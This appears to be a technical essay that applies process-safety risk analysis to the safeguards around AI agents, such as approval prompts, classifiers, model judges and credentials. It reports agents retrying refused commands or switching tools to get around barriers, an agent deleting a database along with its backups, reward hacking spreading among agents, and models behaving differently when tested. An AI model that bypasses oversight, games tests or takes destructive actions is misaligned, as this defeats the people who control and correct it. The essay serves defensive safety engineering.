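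The second column shows the risk if credentials became routinely available, for example because engineers got tired of copying them in and out. The risk would be 20 times as high, even though no barrier had changed. If the team tolerated one loss in 100 years, the deployment would be within that limit with the lucky condition, but without it the risk would be 12 times the limit.

This comparison is the main reason for a team to use LOPA on an agent. The barriers reduce the risk by a factor of 100, and the usual absence of a credential reduces it by a further factor of 20, which is one divided by the chance that a credential is within reach. Everything else appears in both columns and cancels out, so the team can badly misjudge the number of attempts, or either barrier, and still get the ratio between the columns right.

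The 0.006 figure is an average, so the risk on a given day may be quite different. Suppose a credential is in the workspace for 18 days a year, about a twentieth of the time. On those days the risk is at the higher rate of 0.12 a year, and on the other days the agent can't delete anything.

The lucky condition may also fail just when the team needs it. Bridges and colleagues describe a water pipe in Houston that freezes if its electric heating loses power in cold weather. If the power fails once a year and Houston freezes for one week in 52, the formula gives about 0.02 frozen pipes a year. But freezing weather can cause power failures. If it causes all of them, the pipe freezes once a year.

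The example team has the same problem if urgent repairs are both when engineers copy in a credential and when the agent is most likely to try something drastic. If half of the 12 attempts happen while a credential is present, the correct probability is 1 in 2, even though the credential is there only a twentieth of the time. The expected harm rises from 0.006 to 0.06 a year.

Suppose the team replaces the lucky condition with a credential that doesn't permit deletion, and that this barrier fails 1 time in 20 because someone occasionally grants the credential extra permissions. The formula again gives a risk of 0.006, but that risk now depends on a barrier the team can test and maintain.

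### Frequent attempts and silent faults

LOPA was made for rare events. Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025) explain in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)* that the process industry's main standard for automatic safety systems defines "low demand" as at most one demand a year. The example team's agent exceeds this limit with 12 attempts a year.

King's *SIL Determination and High Demand Mode* shows that multiplying a safety system's failure probability by how often the system is needed can overstate the accident rate when it is needed often. In the example, a shutdown system breaks once in 25 years and staff test it once a year, so its failure probability is 0.02. If the plant needs it once in ten years, the formula gives one accident in 500 years, which is about right. If the plant needs it 100 times a year, the formula gives two accidents a year,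 which is impossible because the system breaks only once in 25 years and an accident can't happen while it works.

King gives a better formula for a single device with a hidden fault:

```
harm per year  =  failure rate × (1 − e^(−attempts per year × test interval / 2))
```

This gives nearly the same answer as LOPA when attempts are rare, but the result levels off at the device's own failure rate when they are frequent. In plants, the usual error is therefore to overestimate the risk and buy a more reliable shutdown system than necessary.

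With agents, the error can be harder to spot, because the same failure probability can describe very different behaviour. Suppose a large company's agents attempt a forbidden action 1,200 times a year, and the only protection is a rule that stops 99% of attempts. The rule might misjudge one attempt in a hundred at random, or it might stop every attempt until a software update silently disables it.

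Say that updates disable the rule 0.24 times a year, or about once in four years, and the company tests it monthly. A fault lasts half a month on average before a test finds it, so the rule is off for 0.24 × 1/24 = 1% of the time. The average is the same as for the random failures, but the harm looks different:

| How the rule fails | Average harm per year | What the company sees |
|---|---|---|
| At random, on 1% of attempts | 12 events | About one event a month |
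| Silently, and nobody notices the harm | 12 events | Nothing in most years, then about 50 events in two weeks |
| Silently, but the first event leads to a repair | 0.24 events | One event about every four years |

The last row corresponds to King's plant, where an explosion reveals to everyone that the shutdown system is broken. A deleted database might also reveal a fault. But if agents are sending customer records to the wrong place, nobody may notice until the next test. More frequent testing greatly reduces the harm from silent faults. If the company in the second row tested the rule daily instead of monthly, the average harm would fall about thirtyfold. Testing alone does not reduce random errors.

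For the example team's approval prompt, multiplication still works if the engineer's mistakes are scattered at random, but it is misleading if "1 in 10" means somebody switches the prompt off for five weeks a year.

Frequent prompts can also make the engineer less reliable, a problem that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". In a later measurement by Anthropic, reported by the developer website Hyrax, testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The chance of failure here rises with the number of prompts, although the formula treats the two as separate.

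Anthropic found that 0.8% of the tool calls agents made through its public API were irreversible, according to jc-aiwiki, a wiki about AI. At that rate, a group of agents making 1,000 calls a day would take about 2,900 irreversible actions a year. Most would be legitimate, such as sending an email to a customer, but an engineer who had to approve them all would soon have answered well over 50 prompts.

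### Agents that try again

Unlike a broken pump, an agent may try again after a refusal. Suppose it rephrases a refused command up to twice, and the engineer has a 10% chance of accepting each of the three requests. The chance that at least one is accepted is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. The expected harm in the first column of the example then rises from 0.006 to 0.016 losses a year, or about one loss every 60 years.

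This calculation is still too simple, because the attempts affect one another. An engineer who has just refused a deletion may recognise it the second time, or may give in to make the prompts stop. Searching the same empty folder again won't turn up a credential, but searching different folders might. The team should therefore treat everything from the agent's first command until it gives up as one attempt, and estimate the chance that any route succeeds.

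Retrying after a block is not always dangerous. Cursor's coding tool uses a classifier, a model that sorts actions into safe and risky, which blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews. The classifier sends the agent an explanation, and the agent can often narrow the action or avoid the risky step. A narrower action may be what the team wants, but the agent could also bypass a barrier by choosing a different tool.

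A persistent agent could also move a decision from a stronger barrier to a weaker one. If Claude keeps attempting actions that the classifier blocks, the software eventually asks the user, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. In the test that Hyrax describes, a classifier caught 89% of the dangerous commands and human testers caught 13.6%. However, a user who knows about the earlier blocks might read the request more carefully.

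### Common abuses after 30 years

In their 2026 review, Bridges and colleagues estimate that analysts have carried out several million LOPAs, and they describe many abuses of the method. One major abuse is taking a value from a list without checking that the plant's own barrier achieves it, or without maintaining the barrier so that it continues to. Companies usually test their equipment, but most have no programme for testing how people respond to critical alarms.

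Analysts also leave out parts of a barrier. A pressure relief valve might fail to open between 0.1% and 2% of the time. But workers sometimes leave another valve closed on the same pipe, which makes the relief valve useless. Several companies found that this happened 1% to 4% of the time, even when the other valve had a tag saying to keep it open. An industry committee decided that analysts should assume a 10% failure probability for the whole arrangement until a site can show that it does better. A team makes the same mistake if it measures how well its approval prompt works but not how often someone bypasses it.

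Other analysts count one barrier twice. Some count one safety system as two independent barriers, although both halves depend on the same controller. Others count two people from the same work group as separate barriers, which the rules forbid. Under that rule, the example team could count either its approval prompt or its deletion delay, but not both, unless someone outside the team handled restorations.

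The review also describes the temptation to "cook" the numbers by adding enabling conditions and modifiers until the calculated risk falls below the company's limit. Calculating the risk with and without accidental protection shows when this has happened, because the second calculation leaves out the extra conditions.

Analysts can also misjudge the harm. Before petrol from an overflowing tank caused massive explosions at Buncefield, most would have expected such a spill to burn in a pool. Some of the barriers that companies now consider necessary would have seemed excessive to them.

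Bridges and colleagues also complain that companies neglect the cause. A scenario usually has several barriers but only one cause, so halving its frequency halves the risk, however the barriers perform. For the example team, clearer instructions could reduce the 12 attempts a year.

Many companies overuse LOPA. Its originators expected analysts to apply it to about 1% to 5% of scenarios, after a group of experienced staff had looked for hazards. Some clients now insist on it for every scenario, in the same meetings where staff look for hazards, which leaves less time to find the ones nobody has thought of. *The Endless "Do Loop" of LOPA*, a conference paper, attributes the overuse partly to a belief that LOPA gives "more correct" answers than judgment. A team deploying an agent could reserve the calculation for the few worst harms the agent could cause.

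### Invented probabilities and false precision

If a team invents its numbers, multiplying them may only make a guess look scientific. Process engineers have more data than most agent teams, and their results are still very uncertain. Bridges and colleagues say that any term in the formula can usually be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. They suggest treating the result as equally uncertain, but concede that this is right only if the errors cancel out. They don't expect the errors to cancel, because the same managers are responsible for all the equipment and staff, so all the terms are likely to get worse together.

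If the estimates in the double calculation all err in the same direction, the combined error could be very large. Suppose the agent makes 120 attempts a year, a credential is within reach half the time, and both barriers always fail. Each of these values is at most ten times the invented value it replaces, but the expected harm is 60 events a year instead of 0.006.

To get licences, nuclear operators calculated that each reactor would have a meltdown about once in a million years. Bridges and colleagues count eight meltdowns in about 9,000 reactor-years, including three that they say were never made public. The five published ones alone give a rate of about one in 1,800 reactor-years, more than 500 times the prediction. Even if the true operating time were twice as long, the rate would still be more than 250 times the prediction. Bridges and colleagues conclude that calculated risks below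 one in 10,000 years are meaningless. Agents have been in use for only a few years, so a team deploying them has even less reason to trust a calculated risk that low.

Bridges and colleagues still recommend LOPA for choosing between ways to reduce risk, and advise "not believing the numbers but believing the comparison". This works best when the options share most of their factors, as in the double calculation, where only the chance of finding a credential affects the ratio. If the invented 1 in 20 could be wrong by a factor of ten either way, the ratio lies between 2 and 200. The team can narrow this wide range by checking how often a usable credential is within reach.

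A ranking based on invented numbers can also be wrong. In the example, losing the lucky condition multiplies the risk by 20, while losing either barrier multiplies it by 10. The difference is too small to matter when the inputs are so uncertain. The 10% miss rate assumed for the approval prompt also looks much too optimistic. Anthropic's testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, so they missed about 86%.

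With that figure, the expected harm is about 0.05 a year with the lucky condition and about one a year without it. The ratio is still 20, but the protections now rank differently. Losing the prompt multiplies the risk by only 1.2, while the deletion delay still reduces it tenfold. The testers may have been less careful than engineers guarding their own database, but the result is a good reason for the team to measure how well its own prompt works. The approval rate alone would not show this. Users approve 97% of the prompts in Claude Code, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, but most of those prompts are probably for safe commands.

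Even a measured value may not apply to a different set of tasks. Anthropic reported that an earlier version of its classifier missed 17% of the actions it should have blocked. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026) tested it on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found that 81% of such actions got through, partly because the agent could make changes through file edits, which the classifier did not check. A team that used the 17% in its calculation could underestimate the miss rate by a factor of nearly five.

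An easy way to deal with this is a sensitivity analysis, in which the team changes one value at a time and sees whether its decision changes. Chambers and colleagues found such an analysis in only one of the seven fuel storage studies they reviewed in detail, and it varied a single value. For the example team, raising the failure probability of either barrier strengthens the case for replacing the lucky condition. Lowering the number of attempts from 12 a year to one weakens it, because the risk without the lucky condition is then 0.01 a year, exactly the limit the team was willing to tolerate. The team should therefore count the attempts in its logs before refining the other numbers.

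## How one cause can disable several barriers

The example team multiplied the failure probabilities of the approval prompt and the deletion delay. This is correct only if one barrier's failure doesn't make the other's more likely. Suppose the same engineer answers the prompt and restores deleted databases. At the end of a double shift, the engineer is so tired that both barriers fail: the engineer approves a deletion without reading it, then goes to bed and sleeps through the alert.

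Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event or fault disables several barriers together. Norway's offshore regulations, which Hauge and Øien quote, require "sufficient independence between barriers" wherever a company needs more than one. Havtil, formerly Petroleum Safety Authority Norway, explains in its guidelines that a single fault or incident should not be able to impair several important barriers at once. Because "sufficient" sets no numerical threshold, engineers need a way to estimate how much a shared cause matters.

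### The beta-factor model

One popular method is the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures strike all the redundant components together, and that the rest happen independently. Redundant components are ones that do the same job, so that one can fail without harm. For two components that each fail with probability p, the formula is approximately:

```
chance that both fail  =  β × p  +  ((1 − β) × p)²
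```

The first term covers shared failures and the second covers coincidences. If the example team's barriers each fail 1 time in 10 and are independent, the probability that they fail together is 0.01. With β at 0.1, that probability rises to 0.01 + 0.0081 = 0.0181. If a usable credential is always within reach, 12 attempts a year then cause about 0.22 harmful events, compared with 0.12 if the barriers were independent. With the lucky condition included, the expected number of harmful events rises from 0.006 to 0.011 a year, slightly above the team's limit of one loss in 100 years.

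The effect is much larger for more reliable barriers:

| Each barrier fails | Both fail, if independent | Both fail, with β = 0.1 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 55 | 1.8 times |
| 1 time in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 | 11 times |
| 1 time in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 9,900 | 101 times |

Adding barriers doesn't help much if they share the same weakness. If three barriers each fail 1 time in 10 and their failures are independent, the chance of total failure is 1 in 1,000. But if a tenth of each barrier's failures come from a cause that disables all of them (β = 0.1), adding the third barrier only reduces the chance of total failure from 1.8 in 100 to 1.1 in 100.

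β is hard to estimate even for equipment that engineers know well. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six Norwegian oil and gas facilities. They suggested values between 11% and 20%, depending on the equipment, compared with 5% to 7% in the industry's handbook. In their worked example, 13 of 54 dangerous failures in liquid-level instruments occurred in three shared events. Three ways of estimating β from these figures gave 24%, 13% and 18%.

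Teams that deploy agents have no comparable records. The model was also made for similar components, such as two valves of the same type. According to the American nuclear regulator, the NRC, the components analysts group together usually resemble each other in mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. An approval prompt and a deletion delay are quite different, so the value of 0.1 only illustrates how inaccurate multiplication can be.

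### What the barriers around an agent share

Hauge and colleagues distinguish the root cause of a common-cause failure from the coupling factor that spreads it. Suppose a well starts producing more sand, which can wear out two similar valves in the same pipe. The sand is the root cause, and the valves' similarity and shared location are coupling factors. Engineers can prevent the joint failure by addressing either the root cause or the coupling factors. For agents, coupling factors are the better place to start, because a team can find out what its barriers have in common but can't list every mistake a model might make.

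If one credential can delete both the data and all the backups, adding more backups doesn't protect against an agent that has that credential. At PocketOS, the agent deleted both the data and the backups.

A model that both writes and reviews a command can also repeat its own mistake. Using a different model as the reviewer won't help if both read the same prompt or files. When a configuration file wrongly labels the production database as staging, two good models can both approve deleting it. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that redundant copies of the last agent in a chain can't correct an error they all received from an earlier agent.

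People and companies can be coupling factors too. One administrator may be able to switch off the approval prompt, widen the agent's permissions and shorten the deletion delay. One cloud provider may check the credential, enforce the delay and store the backups, so a fault in its permission system could affect all three.

Some of these are shared components, whose failures an analyst would ideally model separately instead of including them in β. Hauge and colleagues describe emergency shutdown valves that closed too slowly during a fire. The valves all drew power from a hydraulic unit that workers had recently overhauled, probably leaving air in the lines.

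The example team can do this for its administrator. Suppose the administrator switches off both barriers 1% of the time for urgent migrations. With a credential always within reach, this adds 12 × 0.01 = 0.12 harmful events a year, which doubles the risk. The figure is more useful than a guessed β because the team can check it against the change log and knows what to fix.

### A matrix of barriers and dependencies

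To find shared causes, the team can draw a table with a row for each barrier and a column for each thing the barriers depend on. In each cell, the team writes what the barrier needs from that thing, or what that thing could do to the barrier. An extra row at the top shows where the scenario starts. The example below assumes the team has given the agent a credential without permission to delete, and is considering using a second copy of the agent's model as a reviewer.

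| | On-call engineer | Administrator's login | Cloud provider | Agent's model | Project files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Start of the scenario* | | | | Plans the deletion | May mislabel production |
| Approval prompt | Answers it | Can switch it off | | May write the explanation | |
| Reviewing model | | Can switch it off | | Does the review | Reads them |
| Credential without deletion | | Can widen it | Checks it | | |
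| Deletion delay and alert | Restores the data | Can shorten the delay | Runs the delay | | |
| Backups | Restores the data | Can delete them | Stores them | | |

A column with several entries marks a possible common cause. The administrator's login affects every barrier, so it deserves attention first. The team could require a second person to approve changes to safeguards and keep the login out of any file the agent can read.

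The top row shows that the reviewer depends on the same model and project files that could start the scenario, so whatever starts it may also make the review fail. Using a different model for the review would remove the first dependency. The reviewer could remove the second by checking with the cloud provider which database is in production instead of relying on the project files.

Comparing rows helps the team choose which barriers to combine. The approval prompt and the restricted credential share only one dependency, the administrator's login, while the deletion delay and the backups share three. The team could give the alert to a different engineer and keep one backup with another provider.

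These changes have drawbacks. Hauge and colleagues warn that when a plant uses many different devices, technicians become less familiar with each one, which can lead to human error. A backup with a second provider may be of little use if nobody has practised restoring from it. The matrix also includes only dependencies somebody has thought of, and an entry doesn't show how likely a failure is.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

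Replacing the reviewing model with one from another company removes an entry from the matrix, but the two models may still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers.

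Models from the same company or with the same basic design made more similar errors. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade another, the grader marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same error, so it overrated models less accurate than itself.

Later work found similar patterns elsewhere. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that, across twelve models and 224 programming problems, programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than if their failures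 had been independent.

Shared errors can come from the task as well as from training. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write the same missile-defence program separately, and found that the programs tended to fail on the same inputs. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with coding agents and ran 48 of their programs on a million inputs. At least two programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with the 115 that would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many agents had made the same geometrical mistake. They calculated the circle that passes through three points, but the task required the smallest circle that contains them, which can be different.

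Unlike these studies, *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested models as barriers against harmful actions. It used 560 agent actions that a safeguard should block. The safeguards were four language models acting as judges and a layer of 174 fixed rules that search an action's text for dangerous patterns.

| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both |
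|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a model judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The rules and the judge failed together about as often as independence predicts, but the two judges failed together nearly five times as often as it predicts. The beta-factor formula reproduces the judges' result with a β of about 0.46, far above the 0.11 to 0.20 for offshore equipment. With that β, if the example team replaced its two barriers with model judges that each miss 1 command in 10, it could expect about 0.59 harmful events a year instead of 0.12.

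Yang also calculated how many independent layers each pair was worth. If an escalation to a human counted as a miss, any two judges were worth only 1.2 to 1.4 layers, while the rules paired with one judge were worth 1.9 to 2.1. Pairs of judges from different companies did not clearly do better than pairs from the same company.

The result does not prove that rules and models are independent. Yang's formal test of independence failed, and nobody was adapting their attacks to get past the safeguards. Independent failures are also little help if one layer is weak. On a separate set of actions, many involving cloud systems and credentials, the rules missed 53%. Adding rules for cloud systems reduced the rule layer's misses, but the new rules caught nothing that the three-judge groups had missed. A team should therefore judge a new check by what it catches that the existing checks miss.

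### What a different model buys

A second model can still find errors that the first one misses. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by one model. Two reviews by that model in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review plus one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. However, this pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from a better reviewer rather than a different one. A cheaper model from another company did no better than the original model.

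*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) gives more support for mixing models. Models with similar overall scores made different kinds of errors, and some were more likely than others to overlook a missing step. But these tendencies changed with the type of task, so a team can't assume that two models that complement each other in code review will also do so when checking cloud commands.

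The benefit also depends on how the team combines the models' answers. If one objection is enough to block a command, a harmful command gets through only when every model fails to flag it, though false alarms increase. With a majority vote, two weak models can outvote a good one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models gave the right answer.

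Voting helps more when the team doesn't know which model is best. Among Ron and colleagues' programs, voting groups of three averaged 131 failures per million inputs, compared with 387 for single programs. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst group 419. More than half of the single programs never failed, so most of the improvement came from avoiding a very bad program.

Tunctürk and colleagues found a similar pattern when three models extracted hazard statements from web pages about chemicals. The best model made no errors in 90 runs, the worst made 30, and the majority vote was wrong once. A vote can therefore protect a team from its weakest model without outperforming its best one, but the test covered only nine substances, too few to show precisely how reliable the vote is.

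The program that combines the answers can also fail. Tunctürk and colleagues calculate that if this program failed 5% of the time, the vote would lose most of its advantage over the middle model. Adding a fourth or fifth model would not fix this.

Using different models is a reasonable way to guard against mistakes peculiar to one of them. It doesn't justify multiplying their failure probabilities as if they were independent, and it doesn't protect against a misleading file that all the models read. For a command as easy to define as "delete this database", the team would probably gain more from restricting the agent's credential than from adding a second judge.

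### Agents that check less in a team

Agents can also become less careful because other agents are present. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. They couldn't do both, so they had to choose between safety and cost.

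With Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and only about one point for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. A model's result on one task therefore predicted poorly how its teams would do on another.

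Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer agent worked on its own part, and teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, notice that it missed patients, or try to fix it. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. After the researchers accounted for these three behaviours, the difference fell to four points. For the news recommender, these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

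Adding reviewers did not reliably close the gap, even when the researchers told them to look for safety problems in the whole system. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, let it change any file, and have the manager write a safety specification for everyone.

The study covers only Anthropic's models and no destructive commands, but it suggests that a team may overestimate a barrier by testing it in isolation. For example, a reviewing agent that catches 90% of dangerous commands when it works alone may catch fewer in a group where another agent has supposedly checked the command already. Naming a safety lead may restore the care an agent takes when working alone, but the lead runs the same model as the others, so it is not an independent barrier.

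### Cheating that spreads between agents

A failure can also pass from one agent to the next. Hauge and colleagues call this a cascading failure and distinguish it from a common-cause failure, in which the components don't affect each other. The beta-factor model doesn't cover cascading failures.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents received programming problems with a faulty test, which they could pass only by cheating in a way their instructions forbade. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams whose members could read one another's earlier submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% when all the earlier submissions were honest.

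In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but cheating still spread. The rejected code stayed in the shared record, and 34% of the agents who saw it cheated. Vaid suggests that the record gives agents both a sign that cheating is permitted and a working method. Rejecting the code removes the sign, but other agents can still copy the method.

In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating. In one experiment with a single cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 did after one warning, and two did after a second. Warnings were much less effective once a cheat had been marked as accepted in the record.

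The choice of model mattered greatly in these experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so a team would have to test its own agents. The experiments used only programming problems, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat.

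Something similar could happen to the example team if an agent found a way around the approval prompt and described it in notes that other agents read. More agents might then attempt a deletion, and the prompt would stop fewer of them. The calculation treats the number of attempts and the prompt's failure rate as unrelated, but one note could increase both. The team could record blocked commands in a log for engineers rather than in files that agents read. It could also start each new task with a fresh agent. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents cheated on a problem when a cheat had been accepted on the previous one in the same conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, 39% cheated, close to the 32% among agents that had started with an empty record.

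## Testing whether a barrier works in a live deployment

In its calculation, the example team assumes that its approval prompt and deletion delay each fail 1 time in 10, but nobody has checked either figure. Before testing these barriers, the team has to decide what counts as a failure. Offshore engineers do this by writing performance requirements.

### Requirements that someone can verify

A performance requirement states how well a barrier or one of its elements must work, in terms that someone can check. In a physical security example from Petroleum Safety Authority Norway, a surveillance camera must identify anyone who crosses its zone at a stated speed, even at night or in fog. Guards must verify an alarm and, where relevant, call the police within two minutes. A requirement that guards "stay alert" would not qualify, because no test could show that they had failed to meet it.

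The regulator groups requirements under the three properties it asks about in any barrier: functionality (its effect on events), integrity (whether it is in place and intact) and robustness (whether it copes with unexpected conditions). The example team could write one requirement of each kind for its two barriers:

| | Deletion delay | Approval prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **Functionality** | After a deletion through the dashboard, the command-line tool or the API, an engineer can restore every record for 48 hours. | Engineers refuse at least 90% of planted commands that would delete production. |
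| **Integrity** | Every production database has the 48-hour setting, and the agent's credential can't shorten it. | The prompt appears for every deletion command on every machine that runs the agent. |
| **Robustness** | Someone restores the data in time even if the deletion happens on a Friday night and the first engineer doesn't answer the alert. | Engineers still refuse at least 90% after 50 other prompts in the same session. |

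The 90% comes from the team's calculation, so a team that wants to claim a lower failure probability needs a stricter requirement. The regulator says requirements should normally match the most serious incident. The team should therefore time a restoration of its largest database, because restoring it may take much longer than restoring a small one.

Teams can easily overlook whether a prompt appears at all. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in the mode that skips prompts. Suppose the prompt is missing from a quarter of the example team's sessions, and engineers refuse 90% of dangerous commands in the rest. The barrier then stops only 0.75 × 0.9 = 67.5% of dangerous commands, even though the engineers meet their own requirement.

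### A harmless command on the real path

The simplest test is to run the dangerous command on a harmless target. The team creates an empty database in the production account, with the same settings as the real one, and deletes it by every route the agent could use. If the deletion delay works, an engineer can restore the empty database after each deletion. At PocketOS, this test would have passed for deletions made through the dashboard and failed for those made through the API.

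A stand-in database has to match the real one in whatever property the barrier checks. If a rule protects databases whose names begin with "prod", deleting one called "test-1" doesn't show whether the rule works.

An engineer or a script, rather than the agent, should send the deletion command, using the agent's credential on the agent's machine. Credentials and deletion delays work outside the model, so the team can test them without it. Models may recognise a test and behave more cautiously than they do in ordinary work. If the agent declines to delete the stand-in, the command never reaches the barrier and the team learns nothing about whether the barrier works.

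The team still has to run the agent to see what it does after a refusal, such as whether it searches for another credential. A reassuring result from that test is weaker evidence, because the model may behave differently if it knows that someone is testing it.

### Restore drills

The Petroleum Safety Authority Norway recommends tests and inspections for equipment, and drills or tabletop exercises for the people and tasks in a barrier. Backups need both because a person has to restore them. In a restore drill, the team loads a recent backup into a separate account, compares its records with production and times the process. The comparison can reveal a table missing from every backup, which a list of successful backup jobs would not show.

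If engineers know when a drill will start, it can show that they know how to restore a database, but not that they would notice a missing one. To test both, the team could delete the stand-in database at an inconvenient hour without warning the on-call engineer. The time from deletion to restoration then includes the alert, the engineer's reaction and the restoration. Real alarms can provide the same evidence, and the regulator recommends recording them and checking whether the barrier met its requirements.

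### A known-bad request among ordinary ones

To test the approval prompt, the team can plant a dangerous request among the engineers' ordinary ones. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that projects a fictitious gun or explosive into the X-ray image of a traveller's bag. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training.

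Anthropic's trial with 1,053 paid testers used the same idea. Partway through each session, one prompt's text changed to a clearly dangerous command. The research vendor recorded the tester's answer, and the command never ran. A team can copy this design, as long as its software discards the planted command even when the engineer approves it.

Planted bad requests should be rare, because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. Reading a command is different from searching an image, but a test full of bad requests will probably make engineers look more vigilant than they are.

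Planting requests can also change the behaviour that the team wants to measure. In a study by Becker and colleagues, students searching for a rare letter T among Ls found more Ts when the researchers mixed in extra trials with known targets. When the students searched for both T and O, the benefit for each letter grew with how often the researchers had planted it. An engineer who sees only obvious planted deletions may therefore get better at catching obvious deletions but improve little at catching anything else.

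The engineer should probably get feedback only on the planted requests. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which feedback after every item made people more reluctant to report a target. A long run of confirmed "nothing there" answers seems to teach people to expect no target.

### Removing the lucky condition

All of these tests can pass for the wrong reason. Suppose the team has given the agent a credential that should not permit deletion. It attaches a reporting copy to the stand-in, to match the real database, and the delete command fails. Either the credential or the copy could be responsible:

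| | Credential blocks deletion | Credential allows deletion by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| **Reporting copy attached** | Database survives | Database survives |
| **Reporting copy removed** | Database survives | Database is gone |

While the copy is attached, the result is the same whether or not the credential works, so repeating the test does not help. The team can tell the difference only with a removal test, in which it builds a duplicate of the system, removes the incidental condition (here, the attached copy) and sends the command again. If the command still fails, a designed barrier may have stopped it. The team uses a duplicate because removing the condition from production would expose the real database before anyone knows whether the barrier works.

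Error messages are an imperfect substitute for testing a barrier. The provider might reject a command because the database has an attached copy, without ever checking the credential. The message would then show why the command failed, but not whether the credential would have blocked it if the copy had been gone.

The duplicate can have incidental protections of its own, such as a closed network, so the team should first remove every protection and confirm that the command succeeds. It can then switch on one designed barrier at a time, leaving the incidental conditions out. This follows a rule of the Chartered Institute of Ergonomics and Human Factors. *The CIEHF White Paper on Human Factors in Barrier Management* (McLeod and Randle, 2017) summarises the Institute's position, including the rule that every barrier should be able to stop the event on its own. If a barrier fails this test, the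 team can restore the incidental conditions one by one to find out which had been protecting the database.

In a published evaluation, Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic hired, tested whether text planted by an attacker could make coding agents take harmful actions. None of 720 attacks succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, in which a classifier reviews their actions. But only 0.09% of attacks succeeded when the models ran without this protection, so the perfect score is little evidence about the classifier. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative, because 19% of attacks succeeded without automatic review and 5.8% succeeded with it.

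### How many clean tests are enough

A barrier that passes ten tests may still fail quite often. If it fails with probability p, and the tests are independent, the chance of passing all n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the largest failure probability that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05,   so   p ≈ 3/n
```

If a barrier passes n tests without a failure, the team can claim with 95% confidence that its failure probability is below about 3/n. A barrier with a higher failure probability would pass all n tests less than 5% of the time. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

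Claiming a failure rate of at most 1 in 10 therefore takes about 30 tests without a failure, and claiming at most 1 in 100 takes about 300. With one failure, the 1 in 100 claim needs about 475 tests. If the example team's engineers approve three of 30 planted requests, the observed failure rate is 10%, but the same method only rules out rates above about 24%. At one planted request a week, 30 tests take seven months and 300 take almost six years, so few small teams will ever be able to support a claim of 1 in 100 for human approval.

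Published figures can rest on small samples too. Anthropic reported a 17% miss rate for an early version of its classifier, based on 52 real actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

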